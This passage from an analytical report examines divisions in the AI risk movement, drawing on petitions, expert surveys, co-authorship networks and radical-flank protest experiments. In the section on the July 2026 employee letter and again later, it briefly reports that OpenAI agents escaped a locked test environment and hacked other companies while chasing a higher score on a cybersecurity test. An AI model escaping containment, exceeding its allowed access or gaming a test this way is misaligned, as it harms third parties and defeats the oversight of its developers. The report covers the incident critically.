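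The remaining two predictions are mostly untested. PauseAI demands much discipline and has had two ruptures, as Zald and Ash would expect, but OpenAI has also had two, and nobody has counted the loose networks that stayed together. Iannaccone warned about outside money, and PauseAI did tighten its rules within months of its first large grant, but the new rules were about good manners and a consistent message, not greater sacrifice.

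Five cases are too few to settle any of this. Counting Mechanize, four of the five groups moved towards higher tension. If the direction of each departure were a coin toss, at least four would go that way about 19% of the time. Even that overstates the evidence, because the five departures came from only three parent organisations. The two groups that left OpenAI shared a grievance, and both PauseAI splits involved the same leader, Elmore, who enforced the rule in the first and was disowned in the second. Counted by parent organisation, two cases moved towards higher tension and one did not.

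## How far apart the camps are: signatures, surveys and citation networks

Only a small share of the AI risk movement took part in the splits since 2021, so the splits are a poor guide to how far apart everyone else is. Petitions, surveys and co-authorship records cover more people. But no study appears to measure the distance between all four camps, and several of the best studies compare people in the movement with people outside it.

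### Two statements and Tegmark's two camps

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that would far outperform people at nearly all mental work. The ban would last until the public strongly supported building such a system and scientists broadly agreed that developers could do so safely. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, more than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates.

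The 2025 list was far longer and more varied than that of the May 2023 statement on extinction. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names Hinton and Bengio, who had also signed in 2023, alongside Steve Bannon, the actor Stephen Fry and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The list lacked the heads of the AI companies, who had been among the more than 300 signatories that CIO Dive counted in 2023. Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, invited the chief executives of all the American frontier labs to sign, but none did.

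Tegmark concluded that the AI safety community contains two camps, a split that was hidden in the 2023 statement and became visible with the 2025 one. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members think that competition between companies, or with China, makes superintelligence inevitable, so their own company or country should build it first. Camp B thinks nobody should race, because the result would be uncontrollable or would put too much power in a few hands. According to Tegmark, Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments, while Camp B wants binding standards like those for medicines. Under this scheme, most of the lab-embedded camp would fall into Camp A, all the pause advocates would fall into Camp B, and the safety-focused camp would be divided between the two.

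Some readers replied that naming two sides helps to create them, since people with mixed views would feel they had to pick one. Bristow and colleagues had warned more generally in 2024 that sorting people into exclusive groups makes stereotyping easier and leaves fewer "surprising validators", people who can explain one group to another because nobody expects their support. Tegmark's defenders answered that the two camps have very different goals, and that treating them as allies conceals this.

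Other readers did not fit either description. One wanted the strongest possible global agreement and more safety research in case the agreement never came, but did not want a relatively responsible company to halt on its own. Another supported Camp B but expected it to fail, so they worked on technical ideas that might stop Camp A from killing everyone.

A third reply, *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, described plans instead of camps. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international coordination and build superintelligence later, under better conditions. Plan 2 is to make the outcome as good as possible if the race continues. The two are compatible, and people choose between them largely according to what they think is feasible. Two researchers might both believe that an international halt would be safest, but one gives it a 2% chance and takes a safety job at a frontier lab, while the other gives it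 20% and joins PauseAI. Classifying them by employer would put them in opposite camps, even though both would prefer a halt.

The essay's writer also thinks Plan 2 receives much more money, so even people who prefer it might do more good by supporting Plan 1. That seems right for an individual donor or researcher but less convincing for a company, because a frontier lab that follows Plan 2 by staying near the front adds to the race that Plan 1 is meant to stop. One commenter made a similar objection. Feasibility is therefore a large part of the disagreement, but the plans also conflict where the lab-embedded camp is most important.

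### A letter from inside the companies

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' letter of July 2026, is the best evidence against a clean divide between the camps. It warns that automated AI research could advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it, and that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, so it asks for the US government's help with pacing tools. Its signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. By 2 August it had 1,324 signatories, and Willison (2026) noticed Sutskever's name among them.

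Senior people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, the three companies involved in the splits at OpenAI, signed the same text. Organisations can evidently separate over trust and authority while their leaders still hold similar views on policy.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger thezvi reproduces a count of the letter's signatures on the first evening. The count uses staff numbers from LinkedIn, so the shares of staff who signed are rough.

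| Employer | Signatures | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Anthropic staff signed at about three times the rate of OpenAI staff, which fits the two companies' reputations. The letter called only for preparation, so OpenAI staff who disagreed about slowing down could all sign it. Leo Gao wrote that survival requires coordinating to slow down the race. Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want an international slowdown or even an indefinite ban. A third OpenAI signatory was "not in favor of stopping" and promised to fight a permanent pause.

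Tegmark could fairly respond that the signatories still work for companies that are racing. They hold a position that his scheme leaves out: they will keep going while their competitors do, but would like someone to stop everyone at once. The letter therefore does not show that they belong in Camp B. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI and one of the strongest critics of the labs, called the letter "softpedaling" and objected to it almost clause by clause. He also said he was glad it existed, particularly for its clear request for help. He and the signatories do disagree, but both want governments to be able to slow AI development.

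The letter may have attracted more signatures because of its timing. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident rattled even Altman, who said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training and that the pace of development might have to slow.

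### What signatures cannot show

People sign a particular text publicly, under their own names, so a signature depends on more than belief. The wording matters a great deal. The Center for AI Safety says it kept its 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* short to make it easier for experts to voice concern. The 2026 letter used the word "pace", and thezvi thinks "stop" would have lost many signatures.

Employers also affect who signs. Tegmark said that someone at a top AI company would have signed the 2025 statement but feared the professional consequences. An OpenAI employee replied that colleagues could sign without harm. Even if that is true, fear alone can stop people from signing. In 2026 the pressure may have been to sign, since OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter and Anthropic's chief executive signed it. The higher signing rate at Anthropic could come from stronger belief, lower risk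 or a wish to agree with the boss, and which of these explains it cannot be determined from the count.

A missing signature is even harder to interpret, because people can object to a statement without wanting a race. The same OpenAI employee declined to sign in 2025, arguing that "superintelligence" has no agreed definition and that a ban would drive development into secrecy. Another reader, who had signed the 2023 statement, liked the demand for scientific consensus but not the one for public support, saying that the public has often opposed things that turned out well.

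Comparing the signature lists name by name doesn't show how far apart the camps are. Anyone could sign the 2025 statement, but the 2026 letter was only for employees of frontier companies, so most pause advocates weren't eligible. A petition also reduces any range of opinion to two groups, because people can only sign or not sign. An anonymous survey asking the same people about all three texts would be a better test.

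### Two clusters or a continuum?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) comes closest to such a test. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and 111 responded. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship that Field also attended. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

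| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| People overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The first two rows show a large gap between safety researchers and everyone else. The gap is much smaller in the last two, and the industry respondents were the least likely to call safety work a waste of time. The averages in the safety column warrant caution because they are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven safety researchers answered these questions.

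Field concludes from correlations between experts' answers that they hold one of two worldviews, "AI as controllable tool" or "AI as uncontrollable agent". For instance, people who think AI will have no goals of its own also tend to think that others overstate the risks. But these correlations do not establish that there are two groups of people, because answers can also be correlated when views vary continuously, as height and shoe size do.

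The spread of the answers is more informative, and it shows that opinion was not concentrated at the extremes. The standard deviation was 1.07 for the statement that future AIs will be tools without goals and 1.03 for the statement that advanced AIs will develop a drive for self-preservation. It would have been 2 if half the respondents had strongly agreed and half had strongly disagreed, and about 1.4 if they had spread evenly over the five options. Two milder groups at 2 and 4 would also give a figure of about 1, so clusters are still possible. The belief that some AIs may have welfare that people should care about also did not follow the supposed worldviews. It had little to do with respondents' other views, and 57% agreed with it.

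Earlier interviews also found mixed views. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a project published by the research organisation FAR AI, drew on interviews with 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven accepted the standard story of a takeover by misaligned AI to some degree, and two explicitly rejected it. When asked about the movement's mistakes, some mentioned supporting the leading AI companies and some mentioned campaigning for an unhelpful pause, so the present quarrel was already visible. The experts' views on technology are now out of date, and the sample had a serious gap because nobody from MIRI was available for an interview.

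An informal poll on the Effective Altruism Forum drew 39 votes from people who chose to answer, so it is only anecdotal evidence. Of the voters, 13% wanted nobody ever to build AGI, 26% wanted some form of pause now, 21% wanted a pause if a particular event or threshold was reached, and 31% preferred other regulation. Two voters wanted to accelerate AI in a safe American lab. To answer Tegmark's question, the people in the middle would have to choose a side. A critic pointed out that hardly anyone who controls effective altruism's money or institutions had voted.

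On balance, the data look more like a continuum of belief than two clusters, though no study has properly tested this on the movement itself. People divide more sharply by job and donor than by opinion. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* suggests that this division can then change their opinions, because people who work together come to think alike.

### Who writes papers with whom

Records of joint work do not depend on what people are willing to say. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used co-authorship to study the divide between AI safety and AI ethics. That is not a divide between camps of the AI risk movement, and because they did not measure citations, their figures cannot show who reads whom.

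Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conference venues between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model, in that order, to select 6,442 on safety or ethics. They classed a paper as pure safety if all its matching keywords concerned safety, pure ethics if they all concerned ethics, and mixed otherwise. They labelled each author in the same way, using the keywords in all of that person's papers. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorship links joined people with the same label, a pattern Roytburg and Miller call a schism.

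The 83.1% figure resembles the 87% of karate club friendships that fell within one side, but Zachary could see which side each member joined, whereas the labels here come from the papers themselves. Every joint paper adds the same keywords to all its authors' records, so two people who always write together will get the same label whatever they think of the other field. The labelling method therefore produces part of the 83.1%, and Roytburg and Miller's comparison with randomly shuffled labels does not correct for this.

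Other results in the paper point to a smaller gap. About 51% of the repeat authors were mixed, a larger share than either the purely safety or the purely ethics group. The best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two fields, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that contact depends on a few people. Shuffling the labels lowered the share only to 86.4%, so this concentration mostly reflects how scientific collaboration works in general.

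Only 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs could reach each other through five or fewer links, compared with an expected 21.5% if the labels were random. This is the clearest sign of separation, but pairs of ethics researchers were slightly less connected, at 15.0%. Safety and ethics researchers collaborate less than chance would predict, but these numbers don't justify calling the divide a "schism". The safety category is also broad, since it includes work on robustness and jailbreaking by people who may not fear catastrophe.

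### Whether argument brings people closer

Field found that respondents who knew less about safety research worried less about catastrophe, and suggested that unfamiliarity may explain much of the scepticism. If so, disagreement should shrink once people hear the arguments. The hardest test of this so far was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises the project, and the full report is "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk".

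In April and May 2023 the institute recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in effective altruism. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. For eight weeks both groups read, argued online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The project defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

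| Median answer | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Chance of AI that beats humans at over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

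The concerned group's estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 170 times at the end. Some of this small change had causes other than argument. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three credited the attention that politicians and the public had started paying to AI risk after GPT-4. Each group could nevertheless summarise the other's arguments well, and these sceptics must have spent far longer on the subject than most of Field's respondents, so ignorance cannot fully explain scepticism.

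The two groups nearly agreed about the risk over a thousand years when the question covered a wider set of harms, including large falls in population or well-being. They disagreed mostly about speed. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones when they arrived. Some sceptics also found their own low probability estimates alarming. One wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should produce the same policy response as a 25% chance. People can therefore disagree widely about probability but agree closely on what to do, although the camps usually agree more on probability than on what to do.

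The institute chose participants because they disagreed strongly, so the gap between them does not measure the gap in any wider population. The sceptics were also not accelerationists. A similar exercise between PauseAI and Anthropic staff might go better, because both sides already accept that the danger is serious, or worse, because their jobs and reputations are involved.

Less demanding attempts at persuasion have had mixed results. Field randomly assigned respondents one of four short readings, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the increase could have been due to chance.

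Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, found a clearer effect at a talk Soares gave at Harvard. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Nine of the 15 attendees who knew a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The study had no comparison group, the audience had chosen to attend, and Soares was both speaker and co-author. But newcomers and experts gave similar estimates before the talk, and the newcomers' were higher afterwards, which suggests that persuasion moved the two groups apart.

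Evidence might narrow the gap more than argument. The forecasters looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could do things like copy itself or avoid shutdown. Even the answer to that was expected to close only about 5% of the gap, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points for a typical pair. The sceptics in particular said that real demonstrations would move them more than theory, and OpenAI's escaped agents in July 2026 were a demonstration of roughly this kind. There appears to be no later survey of the same people to show whether it changed their minds.

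Both groups also expected to learn a great deal from whether their own peers changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute suspects this is mostly sensible, because a trusted colleague who changes position has probably seen new evidence. But if everyone in a camp waits for the others to change their minds first, perhaps nobody will.

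## Experiments on how radicals affect support for moderates

Most voters belong to none of the AI camps and probably could not tell them apart, so their opinion of a policy researcher in Washington may depend partly on what a protester does outside an office in San Francisco. Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for the way a movement's more radical groups change support for its moderates.

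Radicals could raise or lower support for moderates. A person asking for safety tests may look reasonable next to someone who blocks a company's doors, an effect psychologists call contrast. Or the public may lump the two together and dismiss everyone who worries about AI as a crank, which is called assimilation. Leicht's worry that protesters will discredit sober policy groups is about assimilation.

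The sociologist Herbert Haines named the "radical flank effect", the effect of radicals on support for moderates, in a 1984 study of the American civil rights movement. According to Social Change Lab, a British group that researches protest, Haines found that white donors gave more money to moderate Black organisations, such as the NAACP, when more radical ones were active. Historical patterns like this are weak evidence that radicals cause support for moderates to rise, because radicals may turn to harsher tactics when moderates are already winning most of the attention. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning who reads about radicals.

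### Radical tactics and radical aims

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 Americans. Each participant read about two groups in the same movement. The description of the first group came in four versions, which varied its tactics and its aims separately. The second group was moderate, and its description was the same for every participant.

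The first experiment, with 1,116 people, was about animal rights. The group with moderate aims wanted better conditions on factory farms, and the one with radical aims wanted people to stop eating animals. Moderate tactics were marches and teach-ins, while radical tactics included blocking the entrances to meat companies' offices and throwing blood and entrails over delivery trucks. The second experiment, with 1,656 people, was about climate change. The radicals in it damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at their employees' cars.

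Reading about radical tactics slightly increased support for the moderates. On a seven-point scale, support for the moderate animal rights group averaged 5.25 among people who had read about radical tactics and 5.01 among those who had not. For the moderate climate group, the averages were 73.15 and 69.31 out of 100. In both cases, the effect size, d (the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers), was about 0.14. This means that a randomly chosen person who had read about radical tactics would support the moderates more than a randomly chosen person who had not about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the tactics made no difference.

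In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics lowered support for the group that used them by 0.95 points and raised support for the moderates by 0.24 points, so the radicals lost about four times as much support as the moderates gained.

Radical aims were also unpopular, but they made no detectable difference to support for the moderates. In the climate experiment, average support for the moderates differed by about half a point out of 100 between the two conditions, and the margin of error makes an effect larger than three points unlikely. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public pays more attention to what activists do than to what they say they want.

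In both experiments, radical tactics raised support for the moderates more when the radical group's aims were moderate than when they were radical. The gains were 0.42 and 0.05 points in the animal rights experiment, and 5.1 and 2.6 points in the climate experiment. Neither difference is statistically significant, so the pattern may be due to chance. But if it holds for AI, Stop AI's blockades would help moderates less because the group demands a permanent ban.

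Every participant in these experiments read about two groups. Simpson and colleagues therefore compared support for moderates alongside a radical group with support for them alongside a peaceful one. They did not test whether moderates would have more support without a second group.

### When the two groups used to be one

Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, ran a similar test without knowing about the first one. Participants read one of three versions of an invented newspaper article about two protest groups. Both groups were peaceful, both were violent, or the main group was peaceful and a smaller one was violent. This design also shows how comparison with a peaceful group affects views of the radicals, since some participants read about the same violent group alongside another violent one.

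The British study had 485 participants and concerned a fictional university that was cutting back on sustainable catering. The violent group harassed people who would not look at its petition, and its demonstration injured a security guard. Support for the peaceful group, measured mainly by willingness to join its protests or give it money, was 4.12 out of 7 when the other group was violent and 3.36 when both were peaceful. The effect size was 0.50, more than three times what Simpson and colleagues found. Comparison with a peaceful group did not significantly reduce support for the violent group.

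In the American study, 455 participants read about campaigners against fracking in Utah, and the result was nearly the reverse. The comparison considerably reduced support for the violent group (d = 0.54), while the peaceful group's gain was small and not statistically significant (d = 0.16). Dasch and colleagues mention one possible reason. The American article described the two groups as a single movement that had split over tactics, while the British one mentioned no shared past. If a known common origin makes it harder for moderates to benefit, PauseAI may gain less from being compared with Stop AI, which its former members founded. But the two studies also differed in country, cause and the kind of violence, so this explanation is only a guess.

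The American study may have been too small to detect an effect. The relevant comparison involved 305 people, which gave it less than a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of 0.16. Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, set out to repeat the study and calculated that a reliable test would need 615 people in each of two groups. The budget allowed for only about 500 in total, so the replication would still probably miss an effect of that size. At the end of October 2025 Kane had run only a ten-person pilot, and no result appears to have followed.

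### A week of protests on the M25

In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing onto the gantries above it. In *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) looked for a flank effect from these real protests rather than from an invented news story. The polling company YouGov asked the same 1,415 people about Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate environmental group, shortly before and after that week.

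Social Change Lab reports that the share of people in its surveys who supported Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew more tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth (p = 0.007) and to identify with it more (p = 0.004).

The protests probably account for only part of the rise in support for Friends of the Earth. Support rose by about 0.09 points for each extra point of awareness of Just Stop Oil, and average awareness rose by 0.21 points. If both figures are in raw scale points, the protests explain about 0.02 of the 0.06-point rise in average support. The UN climate conference COP27 took place in the same fortnight and may explain much of the rest. People also weren't randomly assigned to hear about the protests. Someone who started following climate news that week would have learned more about Just Stop Oil and might have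 warmed to Friends of the Earth for other reasons.

Growing awareness of Just Stop Oil was not associated with growing support for climate policies. The relationship was slightly negative and could easily be due to chance. There were also signs of polarisation. As people heard more about the protests, those who already disliked Friends of the Earth became less supportive of climate policy and its admirers became more supportive, but this pattern in the before-and-after changes was not statistically significant. Social Change Lab's *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss* describes three surveys of about 2,000 people each from earlier that year, taken before, during and near the end of a campaign against oil depots. Support for climate policies did not fall then either.

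### A larger experiment that found no benefit

The largest experiment, by contrast, found that extreme protests did not increase support for a more moderate climate group. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports on a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens, more than twice as many people as in the four experiments above combined. Participants either read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure, or were in a control group. The extreme actions reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and more extreme actions caused larger reductions.

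This fits earlier work by two of the researchers who later found the benefit to moderates. In three experiments on animal rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, by Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, found that extreme tactics lowered support for the cause because people identified less with the movement. In two further studies, activists said they were willing to use such tactics because they expected them to win the public over. Feinberg and colleagues call this the activist's dilemma, since the actions that attract the most attention also tend to drive supporters away. Their definition of extreme tactics includes inflammatory rhetoric, so a lawful group can also lose support this way, and Elmore's attacks on individuals might count as extreme.

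Other researchers found that people blame the activists but not their cause. In *Worth the Risk?* (2025), Joly, Wagner and Carstens gave about 1,700 people in Germany one of three reports of a climate protest beside the transport ministry in Berlin. The protesters stood in a park, blocked the street, or blocked the street and were attacked by a driver. People disapproved of the blockade but supported the protesters' demands about as much as before. The participants came from social media and the researchers' own email lists, so they were not a representative sample of Germans. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports a similar result. In the second experiment it describes, extreme protests made people like the activists less but worry more about climate change.

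### Why the results differ

| Study | Cause | People | Support for moderates | Support for the wider cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, first experiment | Animal rights, US | 1,116 | Up (d = 0.14) | No change found |
| Simpson and colleagues, second experiment | Climate, US | 1,656 | Up (d = 0.14) | No change found |
| Dasch and colleagues, British study | Sustainable catering | 485 | Up (d = 0.50) | Not reported |
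| Dasch and colleagues, American study | Fracking | 455 | Unclear (d = 0.16) | No change, but the question was confusing |
| Ostarek and colleagues | Climate, UK | 1,415 | Up slightly | No link with awareness of the protests |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | Climate, France | 8,001 | No gain found | Down |

Identification probably explains much of the disagreement. People tend to support groups whose members seem like themselves, and since most people think of themselves as reasonable, they back away from radicals. Moderates seem more like ordinary people when the public sees them as a separate group from the radicals (contrast), but they lose support too when the public sees a single movement (assimilation). In their climate experiment, Simpson and colleagues found a slight assimilation effect alongside a larger contrast effect. They measured identification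 but didn't manipulate it, so some people may have identified with the moderates because they already supported them.

Prior sympathy also matters. In the American study by Dasch and colleagues, people who cared about the environment supported the peaceful group more when it appeared beside a violent one, while unsympathetic people did not change their minds, but the difference between sympathetic and unsympathetic people was not statistically significant. In the British study nearly everyone was sympathetic, which may be one reason the moderates gained so much. Joly and colleagues cite an American experiment by Bugden in which protest and civil disobedience raised support for the climate movement, but only among Democrats and independents who accepted that humans cause climate change.

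The procedure can also bias the result towards contrast, as Simpson and colleagues acknowledge, because participants read about two groups within a few minutes and easily notice the difference between them. Outside the experiment, someone who hears about a blockade and a policy report months apart may remember only that both were about AI.

The best-supported finding is that the radicals themselves lose support. A small benefit to moderates is plausible in some settings, but the French result makes it unwise to count on it, and only one British study, of 485 people, suggests a large benefit.

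### From invented stories to policy

Most of these studies used fictional news reports and measured opinion within minutes. Even the motorway surveys covered only about two weeks. It is also easy to say that one would attend a protest or donate, and many people who say so will do neither.

None of the studies measured effects on legislation. A small shift in public opinion may not change any laws, and a blockade that the public hates could still push a government to act. The participants were also ordinary members of the public, whereas the safety-focused camp's insider strategy depends on the opinion of a few hundred officials and donors. These people know the groups better than survey respondents do and may have stronger reasons to avoid associations that could embarrass them.

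There appears to be no experiment on how the public reacts to AI protest. *Go mobilize lessons from GM protests for pausing AI* noted in 2023 that there was no significant research on whether such protests work, and studied European campaigns against genetically modified crops instead. The nearest AI experiment is probably *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), which gave some participants a packet of "Doomsday" articles about severe risks and compared their views before and after. It did not involve protesters, so it doesn't show how radicals affect support for moderates. The conclusions about AI below are therefore extrapolated from experiments about animals, catering and the climate.

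### Blockades, arrests and hunger strikes

PauseAI is a radical flank for the safety-focused camp only in its aims, since it wants a halt but obeys the law. Some people hope that its demand makes safety testing look like a compromise, and others fear that it makes all regulation look hysterical. The experiments by Simpson and colleagues support neither view, because radical aims without radical tactics did not affect support for the moderates.

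Stop AI's blockades are closer to the tactics in the experiments, though much milder than most of them. The best-documented recent case was on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic listed its shares, when more than 100 people demonstrated outside its San Francisco headquarters. Many wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. Pho (2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*) saw at least four protesters in handcuffs for blocking the front doors. One was Guido Reichstadter, whom Stop AI had removed the year before. Police said they would ticket and release all four.

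Radicals can make moderates look reasonable by contrast only if the public can tell the groups apart, which was difficult on the day of the Anthropic IPO protests. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September, was in the same crowd as the protesters who were arrested, and that David Krueger, an AI professor, gave a speech. Police arrested at least four more people at the Nasdaq building in New York. *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO* (Wilkins, 2026) attributes that protest to Stop Funding Billionaires, a group mainly worried that pension funds would lose money when AI shares fell. Anyone who saw only a headline about arrests at Anthropic's listing could not have known that the two protests had different organisers and complaints.

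Hunger strikes are harder to classify, because the person at risk is the protester. In September 2025 Reichstadter fasted outside Anthropic's offices for 30 days, and the concurrent strike outside Google DeepMind in London ended sooner. On 23 November 2026, four days after the listing, Elliot Callender, aged 22, began another strike at Anthropic. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) lists among the demands that Anthropic stop work on recursive self-improvement, stop developing AI, spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue lobbying for a treaty, and put a message headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products. But meeting any one of eight conditions would end the strike, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). A second person joined on the second day, and on Thanksgiving several others sat with Callender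 around a table of empty plates.

The only experimental evidence on hunger strikes here comes from a laboratory study by Arves and colleagues, which Joly and colleagues summarise. People who read that a rebel group used hunger strikes or demonstrations thought better of it than people who heard nothing about its tactics. Blockades and sit-ins made no significant difference. Rebel groups are very different from AI activists, but the result makes sense, because a hunger strike shows commitment without inconveniencing anybody. If it holds for AI, hunger strikers are less likely than blockaders to lose support themselves, but they may also do less to make other groups look moderate.

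On 2 December, the tenth day of the strike, Pho (2026) pointed to a gap between the movement's urgency and its reluctance to take drastic measures in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*. The experiments suggest one sensible reason for that reluctance. A group that turns to harsh tactics should expect to lose support, while any benefit goes to other groups in the movement. Each group would therefore prefer that another do the blockading, and would want to distance itself visibly from any group that does.

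These effects depend on how many people have heard of the radical group. Over 92% of British adults told YouGov that they had heard of Just Stop Oil. A demonstration of about 100 people can hardly change national opinion in either direction unless it gets enormous news coverage.

### The attack on Altman's home

In April 2026, a 20-year-old man allegedly tried to firebomb Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. He then went to OpenAI's headquarters, where he allegedly hit the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Both incidents received extensive coverage.

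PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said the suspect had never been a member. Goldman reports that both had come across him online. He had joined PauseAI's public chat server two years earlier and posted 34 messages. One, from December 2025, read "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI said none of the messages explicitly called for violence. On Stop AI's forum, he introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says he received a firm yes and never posted there again.

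Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher and author of the newsletter *AI Panic*, blames the message more than the membership rules. She accepts that Elmore never advocates violence, but argues that when prominent figures such as Yudkowsky keep saying extinction is near, nobody should be surprised if a young, anxious follower does something extreme. She counts the threat that led OpenAI to lock down its offices in November 2025 as an earlier warning. That case is more awkward for the groups because the threat allegedly came from Stop AI's co-founder, Sam Kirchner.

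The groups reply that they channel fear into lawful or at least peaceful action. Elmore said that PauseAI vets its volunteers and controls its messages tightly, and that the suspect never got beyond a public server. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, thought the attack made peaceful organising more important, because organising gives people "something other than violence to do". Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, said it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups. He added that ignoring people's concerns can also feed resentment.

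Both accounts are plausible, and the flank experiments can't show which is right. They measure the average opinion of hundreds of bystanders, whereas radicalisation concerns the very few people who might act. One suspect, who read the forums and left when he could not discuss violence, fits both accounts. He had absorbed the urgency, which is consistent with Weiss-Blatt's account, but he allegedly acted only after he had stopped taking part in the forum of Sizemore's group, which is consistent with hers. A proper test would compare people who hear the same warnings with and without a peaceful group to join. If Weiss-Blatt is right, that is a reason to take care over how to warn people, but it has no bearing on whether the warnings are true.

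The argument over who was responsible for the attack probably affected moderates more than the violence itself did. Simpson and colleagues expect the contrast effect to weaken, and perhaps reverse, when opponents persuade the public that radicals and moderates are the same people. They expect it to grow when moderates openly distance themselves. Weiss-Blatt's criticism, which links the suspect to PauseAI and through it to Yudkowsky, encourages the public to see them as the same, while the groups' denials were an attempt to create distance. Elmore expects the public to learn the difference, making it harder to paint everyone "with one brush". She was travelling to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened, and when she landed, reporters wanted to ask her about the suspect.

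## What division does to influence over law and policy

A divided movement loses some influence because its members, like Holly Elmore in Washington, spend time answering for one another. Nobody appears to have measured the total loss for the AI risk movement, so it is best to start with the parts that can be counted.

### The parts of coordination cost

| Part | What someone could count | Example |
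|---|---|---|
| Bargaining time | Weeks between a first draft and an agreed text | Anthropic's requests for changes to a California bill in the summer of 2024 |
| Duplicated work | Groups paying for the same research, lobbying or recruitment | PauseAI and PauseAI US both raising money and recruiting for a pause |
| Contradictory requests | Incompatible demands that reach the same legislator | Calls for a halt alongside Dario Amodei's claim that a halt is undesirable |
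| Public attacks on allies | Hostile statements, and hours spent answering them | Elmore's attacks on people who work at AI companies |
| Divided funds | Gifts that donors withhold to avoid an association | The claim that big funders avoided PauseAI because of PauseAI US |

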